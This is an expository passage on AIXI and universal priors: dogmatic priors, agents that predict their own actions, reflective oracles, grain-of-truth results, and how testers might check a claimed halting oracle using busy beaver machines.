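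Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts each reward when it arrives, whether or not the environment later ends. Since rewards are never negative, further calculation can only raise the total, so a program can approximate it from below. Dividing this total by the probability of the history so far, which a program can also approximate from below, gives a limit-computable expected reward. An ε-optimal AIXI with an infinite horizon is therefore limit computable, so anyone with a halting oracle and enough time and memory could run it.

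### Why good predictions do not guarantee good actions

The dominance bound limits AIXI's log loss on the percepts it receives, whatever produces them. But the bound compares predictors that see the same data, and agents that act differently see different data. AIXI could therefore predict the results of its own actions perfectly and still be badly wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

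Suppose an agent opens one of two doors every day. The left door always gives a reward of 0.5 and the right door always gives 1, but the agent is nearly certain that opening the right door would end all future rewards. It therefore opens the left door every day and predicts the reward correctly. Its belief about the right door never changes, because it gets no evidence about what that door does.

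Even in computable worlds, AIXI is guaranteed to learn only the value of its own behaviour. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI explores when it expects to gain from it, and stops once it is certain enough. No other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, but this does not imply that AIXI does well in any particular environment.

Even less is known about uncomputable worlds. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume the true environment is among its hypotheses. Without that assumption, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, and it may never identify what causes what. An agent that only observes can predict well without understanding causes, but to act well, an agent needs to know what its actions would cause. Demski and Garrabrant say nobody knows whether AIXI would perform well in such a world.

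### Priors that prevent exploration

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how a prior can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. Take any computable policy π, such as always opening the left door, and let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments. Define a "hell" environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent departs from it. The new prior is the mixture

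$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This "dogmatic" prior is still universal, since it gives positive weight to every environment that ξ does. ν and ξ make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so no observation can change the probabilities the agent gives them, which stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that any departure from π leads to hell. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even if departing earns the maximum reward under ξ, its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore sticks to π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01.

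ξ′ predicts almost as well as ξ. It gives every sequence of percepts at least 1/200 of the probability that ξ does, so its total log loss is at most 8 bits higher. Replacing ξ with ξ′ can still prevent an agent from ever exploring.

A corollary of the theorem also covers uncomputable environments, including worlds that contain a genuine halting oracle. For any computable policy π and any margin ε, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that makes AIXI's total discounted reward differ from that of π by less than ε in every environment. They divide each total by the greatest possible amount, so that it lies between 0 and 1.

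Some of the results are absurd, such as AIXI losing to an agent that guesses at random. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π does no better than π, while random guessing gets half the bits right on average. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, however, it does well, because a threat about the distant future cannot deter it.

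In another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, AIXI has no preference between actions. Suppose AIXI has a lifetime of m cycles and two possible actions. The universal machine uses the first m bits of every program to determine which of the agent's actions to swap before passing them to the rest of the program. These bits are random, so every sequence of actions has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

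Leike and Hutter agree that such universal machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one that could be used to exclude them. Requiring short translations to and from a standard machine leaves the same problem of choosing the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the universal machine. The theorem does not show that an AIXI with a more ordinary prior would be this timid.

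Extra exploration can overcome a bad prior. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that this agent's expected future reward approaches the best possible in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives a limit-computable agent that meets a weaker version of this standard.

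But exploration can be disastrous if some mistakes are permanent, so AIXI's caution may be an advantage in such cases. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap can still satisfy the standard by doing as well as possible inside it. These guarantees also assume that the environment is one of the agent's hypotheses, so they do not cover worlds with a halting oracle.

### Paying to consult an oracle

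A betting game illustrates how AIXI might behave when a real halting oracle is available. In each round, the agent bets on the next binary digit of Chaitin's Omega. A correct bet pays 80 cents and a wrong one pays nothing. The agent also receives 20 cents per round, which it can keep or spend on consulting the oracle. If it pays, a screen shows the correct digit before it bets. The house uses the same oracle to settle the bets.

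AIXI has no hypothesis under which the screen is connected to a halting oracle, but it doesn't need such a hypothesis to win its bets. As with the two boxes that print the same digits of Omega, a computable hypothesis can treat the first digit as a coin flip and the second as a copy of it. This "copying" hypothesis is wrong about where the digits come from, but an agent with this belief would bet on the displayed digit and win every time.

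Two results support the claim that AIXI can learn this. By the dominance bound, its total log loss on the screens and results exceeds that of the copying hypothesis by at most a constant, whatever the agent does. The game also resembles the sequences of repeated bits that Lattimore and colleagues study. On those sequences, the normalized predictor's probability for the correct repeated bit converges to 1. Ordinary M's may not, but it stays above some fixed positive level while its probability for the wrong bit goes to zero. An AIXI that consulted the oracle in every round should therefore come to bet on the displayed digit. This is an extrapolation, because Lattimore and colleagues' theorem covers a predictor that sees every bit, whereas AIXI decides when to look.

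However, AIXI might never pay for a consultation. Suppose it takes only two hypotheses seriously. Either the screen always shows the winning digit, or it shows random digits unrelated to the result. Under both hypotheses, the winning digits look like coin flips to an agent that doesn't consult. The expected rewards per round are then as follows.

| Agent's choice | Screen shows the winning digit | Screen shows random digits |
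|---|---|---|
| Pay and follow the screen | 80 cents | 40 cents |
| Keep the 20 cents and guess | 60 cents | 60 cents |

The agent can test the screen by paying and following it until it is wrong once. If the digits are random, this takes two rounds on average and costs 40 cents in total. If the screen is reliable, the agent gains 20 cents in every remaining round. Let q be the probability that the screen is reliable and H the number of rounds left. For large H, testing is worthwhile if

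$$20\,H\,q > 40\,(1-q), \qquad\text{or}\qquad H > \frac{2(1-q)}{q}.$$

If q is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, the agent needs at least 2.1 million more rounds, which take 24 days at one round per second. An agent that expects a shorter game never consults the oracle. It doesn't change its mind later, because it gets no evidence about the screen without looking at it, and the number of remaining rounds keeps falling. An agent that does consult the oracle learns quickly, since each correct digit doubles the odds that the screen is reliable. After 20 correct digits, the odds are about even.

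These calculations are only an illustration, since the real AIXI weighs infinitely many hypotheses, but with a dogmatic prior the failure can be proved. Let π be the policy of never paying and always betting on 1, which earns about 60 cents per round. By Leike and Hutter's corollary, some universal prior keeps AIXI's average discounted reward within one cent of π's, although consulting the oracle would earn 80 cents. This holds however patient the agent is, because the choice of prior can depend on the agent's discounting.

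An agent using Thompson sampling would probably try the oracle eventually. With the same two hypotheses and the same q, it would draw the copying hypothesis about once in a million draws, and a few successful consultations would make that hypothesis much more likely to be drawn again.

### Agents that predict their own actions

A physical agent is part of the world, so the same laws should explain its actions and its observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way to build this into AIXI. The resulting agent, joint AIXI, applies the universal prior to the whole history of actions and percepts, so its hypotheses predict both. It still chooses actions to maximize expected reward.

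AIXI chooses its actions by maximizing expected reward, which is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Its history includes those actions, so it may not come from a process that AIXI considers possible. In that case the convergence theorem does not apply, even if the environment is computable. Wyeth and Hutter found few useful guarantees about the actions, so they treat them as if an adversary had chosen them.

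In ordinary AIXI, a hypothesis loses weight only by predicting percepts badly, but in joint AIXI it can also lose weight by predicting the agent's actions badly. Suppose two hypotheses make the same predictions about percepts, but one predicts the agent's last ten actions with certainty and the other gives each a probability of one half. The odds between them shift by a factor of 1,024 in favour of the first. The agent therefore treats its own choices as evidence about which world it is in, as in evidential decision theory.

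Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn an extremely simple environment, which returns whatever bit the agent has just chosen. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts so far tends to zero, so its total log loss grows without limit. Ordinary AIXI's total log loss in this environment stays below a fixed number of bits for every sequence of actions.

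The proof uses Lattimore and colleagues' method for constructing strings after which M expects the data to end. The method starts with a number n and an empty string. Whenever the programs found so far give one possible next bit a total weight above $2^{-n}$, the method adds the opposite bit. Each addition reduces the remaining weight by at least $2^{-n}$, so the string eventually stops growing. The two possible next bits then have a combined weight of at most $2^{1-n}$.

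The finished string has much more weight than all its continuations combined, because a short program that contains n can follow this procedure and print it. If n is 100, that program needs about 14 bits to specify n, plus a constant number of bits, c, for its instructions. M therefore gives the string a weight of at least about $2^{-14-c}$, but gives its continuations a total of only $2^{-99}$. Nearly all the string's weight comes from programs that print it and then print nothing more.

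Joining such strings for increasing n gives a sequence of actions on which joint AIXI keeps expecting the history to end. No program can produce the whole sequence, because it would have to determine when each string had stopped growing for good, which is a halting question. A machine with a halting oracle could produce it.

Normalization removes this failure in deterministic environments. If such an environment is in AIXI's class and never ends, the probability that the normalized version assigns to the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem.

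It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would itself ever choose a harmful sequence of actions. We could rule this out for a computable agent, because every harmful sequence is uncomputable, but joint AIXI's choices may be uncomputable too. Wyeth and Hutter therefore do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. They favour a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle, which makes the agent no harder to compute than its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, for agents that predict themselves and one another.

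## Priors that give uncomputable worlds positive probability

An agent that uses M can never believe in a halting oracle, because all of M's hypotheses are ordinary programs. A prior with a broader set of hypotheses would allow that belief, but each one proposed so far leaves out some uncomputable worlds that people can describe almost as easily as the ones it includes.

### Programs with a halting oracle

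The simplest change is to let the programs in M consult a halting oracle, H. The new prior is

$$M^H(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U^H(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x}2^{-|p|},$$

where $U^H$ is a universal machine that can query H. A short program can now print the correct halting answer for every program in turn. If it is c bits long, $M^H$ never loses more than c bits in total on those answers, however many there are. $M^H$ also loses only a constant on the digits of Omega, where M loses about one bit per digit.

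An agent with this prior could come to believe in the aliens' box, but not in a stronger box that solves the halting problem for machines that consult H. Dai noted that using a more powerful type of computer only raises the level at which the problem occurs.

Kusum notes that whichever deterministic oracle the programs use, computing the best predictor's forecasts requires a stronger oracle. Like AIXI, an agent that makes these forecasts is therefore always more powerful than the worlds it considers possible.

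Averaging the priors for all the levels, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, would give positive probability to a box for any single level of the arithmetical hierarchy. It would still give zero probability to a box that decides every sentence of arithmetic, as Hogarth's largest spacetime would, because no single level contains all those answers.

No prior can give positive probability to every infinite sequence. At most $2^k$ sequences can each have a probability of $2^{-k}$ or more, so only countably many can have positive probability, and there are uncountably many sequences. Most of them have no finite description, so nobody could propose them as hypotheses anyway, and the dispute is over the ones that someone can describe.

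### Machines that revise their output

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* covers uncomputable worlds without using an oracle, by letting ordinary machines correct what they have already printed. It compares three types of machine.

| Machine | Permitted corrections | Example of what it can print |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | None | The digits of π |
| Enumerable output | Only those that make the output larger, read as a binary fraction | The digits of Omega |
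| General | Any | The halting answers, with 0 for "halts" |

M uses monotone machines, which cannot change what they have already printed. To show what the other machines can do, Schmidhuber describes a universe whose apparently random events follow the list of which programs halt. No program can print this list without corrections, but a short one can produce it by starting with all 0s and changing the nth digit to 1 if the nth program halts.

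Feeding coin flips to a universal enumerable output machine gives a prior that dominates M. This prior gives the halting list and Omega each a fixed positive probability, so its total log loss on either is bounded. It is also limit computable, so one can approximate it without an oracle.

Whether this prior gives a box positive probability depends on how the box writes its answers. Suppose the box prints 0 for "halts" and 1 for "never halts". The obvious program would have to change 1s to 0s, which makes the output smaller, and no other program can avoid this. If one could, it would approach this list from below, while the program for the opposite encoding approached the list with 0s and 1s swapped from below. Together they would bound every digit from above and below, which would solve the halting problem. An agent that saw only the answers, in order, could therefore give positive probability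 to a box that prints 1 for "halts" but not to an otherwise identical box that prints 0. It would still predict the second box's answers as well as M does, up to a constant.

General machines remove this asymmetry. They can print exactly the infinite sequences that a machine with a halting oracle can compute, so a prior over their programs gives positive probability to the same deterministic worlds as $M^H$. But some general programs keep changing a digit forever, and Schmidhuber proves that no program can determine which ones do, even if it can revise its answer finitely many times. The resulting prior is not limit computable. In the discussion of Dai's post on Berry's paradox, the researcher Abram Demski suggested, as a partial remedy, counting a program after a theorem prover has shown that its output settles.

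*On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) examines which classes of priors contain a member that dominates the whole class. Any countable class is dominated by some weighted average of its members, but that average may fall outside the class.

| Class of priors | Contains its own universal member? | Does any limit-computable prior dominate it? |
|---|---|---|
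| Computable | No | Yes |
| Lower semicomputable | Yes (M) | Yes |
| Schmidhuber's, from enumerable output machines | Yes | Yes |
| Limit computable | No | No |

The proof for the last row, which Schmidhuber credits to Hutter, assumes for contradiction that some limit-computable prior P over the whole numbers dominates all the others. It divides the numbers into consecutive blocks, with at least 2n numbers in the nth block, and constructs another prior Q. In the nth block, Q gives positive probability only to the number that is least likely under P, and gives it n times the probability that P does. That number has at most 1/(2n) of the block's probability under P, so Q gives the block at most half the probability that P does, and Q's total stays within 1. Q is also limit computable, provided that the number selected in each block changes only when the estimates of P change substantially.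 But Q exceeds P by a factor of about n at the selected number in the nth block, so no constant makes P dominate Q.

Schmidhuber doubted that our universe needs such broad priors. He thought a "speed prior" might be more plausible. Under this prior, everything that takes longer than t steps to compute has a combined probability of 1/t, so uncomputable histories have probability zero.

### Descriptions in set theory

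Dai proposed measuring complexity by the length of a description in formal set theory, instead of using the hierarchy of machines. A description of $l$ symbols, from an alphabet of $n$ symbols, would contribute $n^{-l}$ to the probability of whatever it describes. Each description must mark its own end, or the total would be infinite. With 20 symbols, a description 100 symbols long contributes $20^{-100}$, or about $2^{-432}$, so a predictor with this prior would never lose more than about 432 bits on the sequence described.

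Set theory can define halting, every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, and truth in arithmetic, so the prior gives positive probability to all the boxes mentioned so far. But no oracle in the arithmetical hierarchy could calculate the prior. Sometimes the standard axioms do not settle which object a description picks out. For example, "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, and 1 otherwise" should add to the probability of either 0 or 1, but the axioms can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. An agent with this prior would need some way to act while uncertain about what its prior is.

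### The argument from Tarski's theorem

Dai soon noticed that even the set-theoretic prior excludes a box that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true. Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not. The complete list of the box's answers therefore has no description in set theory, so the prior gives it zero probability.

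Adding a word for "true in set theory" to the language would make it possible to describe the box. But a box that decided the truth of sentences in this richer language would again have no description in that language.

The argument applies to every prior whose hypotheses are those definable in one fixed language that can express arithmetic. It shows that people can always describe a device outside such a prior by moving to a richer language, but not that the device could exist or that anyone could get good evidence for it. A person who reasons in a fixed language faces the same limit, so it is not peculiar to formal theories of induction.

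In the 2009 discussion, Dai looked for a natural place to stop and suggested a language containing all the truths that computable minds can prove. Demski replied that this would include every truth that anyone can state in finitely many words, because for each one there is a computable logic that takes it as an axiom. The difficulty is knowing which axioms are true.

### The argument from Berry's paradox

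Berry's paradox concerns "the smallest whole number not definable in fewer than twelve words", a phrase that seems to define that number in eleven. Dai adapted it to priors. Take any prior P, and let x be the smallest number for which

$$P(x) < \frac{1}{3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3}.$$

The denominator is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion high. This definition of x is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions ought to give x far more probability than P does. Since P was arbitrary, it seems that no prior is universal.

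If P is computable, the argument succeeds. A short program can search for x, so P gives almost no probability to a number that a short program can print. If P is a universal prior like M, however, no program can use the definition of x to find it. Every program that prints x is extremely long, so giving x so little probability is correct by the standard of a prior over programs. The argument then persuades only someone who already thinks that short uncomputable descriptions should count.

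Demski made a related objection, that description length might not be the only thing that should determine a prior. Dai answered with a version that does not mention description length. Given P, define a second prior by

$$P'(x)=\begin{cases}3^{-n} & \text{if } x \text{ is the least object with } P(x)<1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow n),\\ c\,P(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For n = 2, P gives the chosen object less than one part in 7.6 trillion and P′ gives it 1/9, which is at least 847 billion times as much. The ratio grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate P′. The definition of P′ needs a language at most one level richer than the language that defines P.

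This argument extends Hutter's proof about limit-computable priors to any definable prior, so there is always a better prior one level up. It identifies an endless series of objects to which P gives much too little probability, whereas the argument from Tarski's theorem identifies a world to which P gives none.

Yudkowsky's defence of M, that it only has to predict as well as methods someone could compute, also applies here. If P is M, nobody can compute P′, so it does not matter in practice that P′ predicts better. Demski concluded that anyone who asks for a better prior is asking for extra properties, such as the ability to recognize a halting oracle, rather than better predictions, because people could use a prior only by approximating it with computation. But Dai pointed out that an agent that could reason with a hypercomputer might, together with the machine, behave like a single agent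 with an uncomputable prior. The defence therefore depends on whether physics permits hypercomputation, and choosing M already assumes that it does not.

Demski also suspected that the phrase "all well-defined priors" has no definite meaning, in which case there is no universal prior to look for. Dai replied that the argument would still defeat any particular candidate.

### Oracles that may answer at random

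A different approach leaves the hierarchy alone and closes the gap between an agent and its hypotheses. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced the reflective oracles mentioned earlier. A query consists of a history x, a threshold p and a randomized program T that may itself consult the oracle, and asks whether T, given x, prints a 1 with a probability greater than p. In the form that Kusum uses, the oracle is reflective if for every T and x there is a number q such that

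$$\Pr(T\text{ prints }1)\;\le\; q\;\le\; 1-\Pr(T\text{ prints }0),$$

and the oracle always answers "yes" if p < q and "no" if p > q. If p = q, it may answer at random with any probabilities. For a program that is certain to print a 0 or a 1, the two bounds coincide, so q is the true probability of a 1.

A program can also do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose it queries whether its own probability of printing a 1 is greater than one half, then prints 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". The oracle would be wrong if it always answered "yes", because the program would never print a 1, or if it always answered "no", because the program would always print a 1. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program prints a 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the oracle would have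 to answer "yes" 30 per cent of the time, so that the program printed a 1 with a probability of 0.7.

Programs can still use the oracle to estimate q. Each query about a new threshold halves the range in which q can lie, so 20 queries determine q to within one part in a million. But no program can establish that q exactly equals a given threshold, which it would need to know to create a contradiction.

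This also avoids Putnam's argument that no computable predictor is universal. Suppose a program D uses the oracle to find which bit a reflective predictor considers less likely, and prints that bit. Whenever the oracle's answer is definite, the predictor loses at least one bit relative to D. If D has a weight of $2^{-100}$ in the predictor's prior, the predictor can lose at most 100 bits to D, so on average at most 100 of the answers can be definite. At all the remaining steps, the predictor's probability is exactly one half and the oracle answers at random. D therefore prints mostly random bits, and the predictor predicts them about as well as any predictor could.

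### Agents that can believe in agents like themselves

Ordinary programs have trouble predicting each other. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins otherwise. If each player is a program that simulates the other before choosing, neither simulation ever finishes. Fallenstein and colleagues note that giving both players a halting oracle does not help, because a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another machine that has one.

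With a reflective oracle, a player needs only one query and no simulation. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the expected utilities of the player's two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player describes a program E that prints a 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2},$$

queries whether this is greater than one half, and takes action 1 after a "yes" and action 0 after a "no". For example, suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. E prints a 1 with a probability of 0.375, so the answer is "no" and the player takes the $20. Ties, which can stop a machine with a halting oracle from ever choosing, cause no difficulty here, because a random answer is as good as any other.

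In matching pennies, the first player in effect asks the oracle whether the second is more likely to show heads than tails, and the second asks whether the first is more likely to show tails. If the second player favoured heads, the first would always show heads, so the second would always show tails, a contradiction. Favouring tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. Both players must therefore show heads exactly half the time, using the oracle's random answers.

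Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this type always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one they play. Each player can treat the other as one more program in the environment, so neither needs a special category for opponents.

These players know the game and each other's programs. A learning agent doesn't, so it needs a prior over programs that use the oracle, and such a program must be able to compute that prior. A weighted average of all these programs may not qualify, because a machine may be able to approach it only from below, and prediction requires dividing one such number by another. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves the problem with a program that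 has access to its own source code. The program divides by the probability that the oracle returns for the program itself, and the oracle distributes any missing probability between the possible outputs. The result belongs to the class of hypotheses and dominates every hypothesis in it. Kusum adds that one can choose the dominant predictor so that the class consists of exactly the hypotheses that a machine could compute from the predictor's predictions.

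The original existence proof gave no method for constructing a reflective oracle. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one such oracle is limit computable. With that oracle, the hypotheses include every computable probability distribution, and every hypothesis is limit computable.

### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game learn to play something close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Large sets of strategies that meet this condition were hard to find, because such a set must also contain the best responses to beliefs about which of its strategies the other players are using.

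One small example is the set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma of the form "cooperate until round t, then defect, and defect for ever if anyone else does". A player who expects the opponent to defect in round 50 does best to defect in round 49, and that strategy is also in the set. But the set covers only one game and one style of play.

The strategies computable with a reflective oracle form a much larger set with the same property. The 2016 construction covers games that the players do not know in advance. Leike describes the class as large but limit computable, and proves that agents using Thompson sampling over it converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable game. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game, which was Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not state or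 prove that case fully correctly. They also use the construction for an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them.

Earlier theorems had suggested that no such solution was possible. John Nachbar's theorem roughly assumes that every randomized strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions the randomized one might take. The reflective class violates this assumption because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries what the tth program on a list would do and does the opposite. The list includes every deterministic program, so each one eventually takes an action that this strategy would never take.

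In their theorem, Dean Foster and Peyton Young add a tiny random real number to each reward. Two actions then almost never have exactly equal values, so rational players stop randomizing and fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so cannot include arbitrary real numbers. This protects their own theorem, but also means their agents cannot represent a world whose rewards depend on an arbitrary uncomputable constant.

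Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles for agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. Like joint AIXI, such an agent predicts its own actions, so it needs a grain of truth even when no other agent is present. The hypothesis class includes all computable universes and the agents themselves. Because the prior favours short programs, it also favours universes with similar agents, since one piece of code can describe several of them. An agent can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice, whereas the standard game-theoretic solution is to defect.

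### What reflective agents cannot represent

A reflective oracle is not a halting oracle, because it need not distinguish a program that prints an answer from one that never prints anything. Suppose a program runs p and prints 1 if p halts. If p halts, then q, the probability the oracle assigns to the program printing 1, must be 1. If p never halts, the program prints nothing, and the definition allows q to be any number from 0 to 1, so the oracle can answer "yes" whether or not p halts.

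One can use this freedom to hide information in the oracle. For example, one could list infinitely many programs that obviously loop forever, and set q for the nth to 1 if the nth ordinary program halts and to 0 if it doesn't. A machine with that reflective oracle could then solve the halting problem for ordinary programs. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. So which uncomputable worlds the agents can give positive probability depends on their oracle.

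Whatever the oracle, its class excludes a box that correctly reports whether programs that consult that same oracle are certain to halt. If a program in the class could reproduce the box's answers, another program could use them to find out whether it was itself certain to halt, and then do the opposite. Random answers don't avoid this contradiction, because the box must give a definite answer every time.

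The game-theoretic results also require all players to share one reflective oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real agents. An opponent with a different oracle might follow a strategy that the other players give zero probability.

If the aliens offered their box to a reflective agent, the agent would predict at least as well as M, up to a constant in total log loss, because the method that gives the reflective class its universal predictor also works with M in place of the weighted average. But unless its own oracle happened to encode the halting answers, the agent would give a genuine halting oracle zero probability, just as M does.

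## Proofs about what testing a claimed oracle can show

Long before Friedman's crystal ball, Davis asked in *Computability and Unsolvability* (1958) how we could rule out that somebody, perhaps visitors from space, would one day hand us a device that computes an uncomputable function. Leitsch and colleagues ask how the recipients could tell whether the device works. Philosophers call this the verification problem.

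Leitsch and colleagues treat the device as a black box, known only by its inputs, its outputs and the time it takes. They call a hypercomputer strong if it answers questions that no Turing machine can answer, and weak if it answers computable questions faster than any Turing machine could. Finite testing cannot settle even the weaker claim. Suppose the seller says the box needs only polynomial time for problems that take every program exponential time. That claim is about how the time grows over all inputs, and a box that has been fast on every input so far may slow down on the next.

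No finite series of tests can confirm either claim. A single wrong answer would refute the claim that a box solves the halting problem, but wrong answers are difficult to recognize.

### Wrong answers that running a program can expose

Suppose the box answers only "halts" or "never halts", and the tester checks its answers by running the programs.

| Box's answer | If the program halts | If the program never halts |
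|---|---|---|
| "Halts" | Right, and running it confirms this | Wrong, but running it never shows this |
| "Never halts" | Wrong, and running it shows this | Right, but running it never confirms this |

A false "never halts" therefore has a finite refutation, namely the program and the number of steps after which it stops. The tester can expose a false "halts" only by proving that the program runs forever.

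The search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how long this can take. In *Three announcements* (2016), Aaronson reported that he, Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear had a 744-state Turing machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false. BusyBeaverWiki, the site of an online community that studies such machines, lists a 120-state version from September 2026 and a 95-state version from October.

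Suppose a tester had asked the box about the 744-state machine in 2016, and the box had answered "halts". Running the machine for any length of time would not have exposed the error. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof takes up about 17 million lines of code, and two organizations that support the proof-checking language Lean endorsed it the next day. The machine therefore never halts, and the proof would have shown that the box's answer was wrong.

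It is still unknown whether some much smaller machines halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided six-state machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. The count had been 964 on 8 September, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers. Volunteers have run all the remaining machines for at least 10¹³ steps, but this is little evidence about whether they halt, because one six-state machine is known to halt only after more steps than any physical computer could count.

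One undecided machine, Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, so its sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. It halts only if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, halting becomes less likely as the sequence goes on. Researchers therefore expect Antihydra to run for ever, but nobody has proved it. If the box answered "halts", they would be surprised but could not show that it was wrong.

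Some machines never halt, but the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a 215-state machine, found by Vladimir Reshetnikov in October 2026, that checks every possible proof in the set theory ZF and halts if one proves that 0 = 1. (ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, which makes no difference here.) If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this, because Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Someone who reasons only in ZF therefore could not refute a box that answered "halts". The first machine known to have this property, from 2016, had 7,910 states.

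Leitsch and colleagues suggest testing a claimed oracle on halting questions whose answers mathematicians have already proved, some with short proofs and some with very long ones. If it answers them all correctly, and takes no longer on those with long proofs, it is probably not searching for proofs as an ordinary program would. But a box with a stored table of answers, or with a fast computer that always waits a second before answering, would give the same result. Leitsch and colleagues conclude that tests of a black box can give only heuristic evidence.

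### Asking for the halting time

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed asking the box to also bound how long a halting program runs. For each program, a constructive halting oracle returns either "never" or a whole number n such that the program halts within n steps. The tester can then detect either kind of error. If the box returns a number, the tester runs the program for that many steps and checks whether it has halted. If the box falsely returns "never", a tester who keeps running the program will eventually see it halt. The hypothesis that a box is a constructive halting oracle is therefore falsifiable, which the philosopher Karl Popper regarded as the mark of a scientific hypothesis.

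A single Busy Beaver number would do the same for every machine with a given number of states. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) describes a 4,888-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so BB(4,888) would settle the conjecture. Blanchard and colleagues report that 25 states are now known to be enough.

Taylor extended the result to every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. One example is the Π₂ question of whether a program p halts on every input. A box that answers "yes" must also give, for any input the tester chooses, a number of steps within which p halts on it. A box that answers "no" must give an input on which p runs for ever. A false "yes" fails once the tester chooses an input on which p runs for ever, because p will not halt within any number of steps the box gives. A false "no" fails when p halts on the input the box gave.

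With more quantifiers, the exchange becomes a longer game. The box supplies the values that its answer implies must exist, the tester supplies the others, and after the last move a program checks who won. If the box's answer is wrong, it has no strategy that always wins, so some finite series of the tester's moves beats it. A tester who tries every series in turn will find a winning one, as long as the box cannot change its earlier moves in response to later ones.

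Taylor concluded that hypercomputation is a meaningful hypothesis that we should not dismiss before looking at the evidence, even if known physics makes it unlikely.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that nobody can observe an arbitrary whole number all at once. A tester receives a limited number of bits per second, so the box must deliver a long number digit by digit, and the tester doesn't know how many digits to expect. A fake oracle could answer "halts" and then print digits forever, and the tester would never catch it in an error.

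Kosoy described a box that could do this consistently. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Its intended model is 0, 1, 2 and so on, but it also has nonstandard models, which contain additional "numbers" larger than all of these. A program that searches for a contradiction in PA and halts if it finds one will never halt, but PA cannot prove this. Adding the axiom "this program halts" to PA therefore creates no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has a model, in which the program halts after a nonstandard number of steps.

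A box whose answers follow this model reports that the program halts. If the tester asks whether it takes more than a million steps, or more than BB(6), the box answers "yes" every time. It can print as many of the first or last digits of the step count as the tester wants. Everything it prints is consistent with PA, even though the program never halts.

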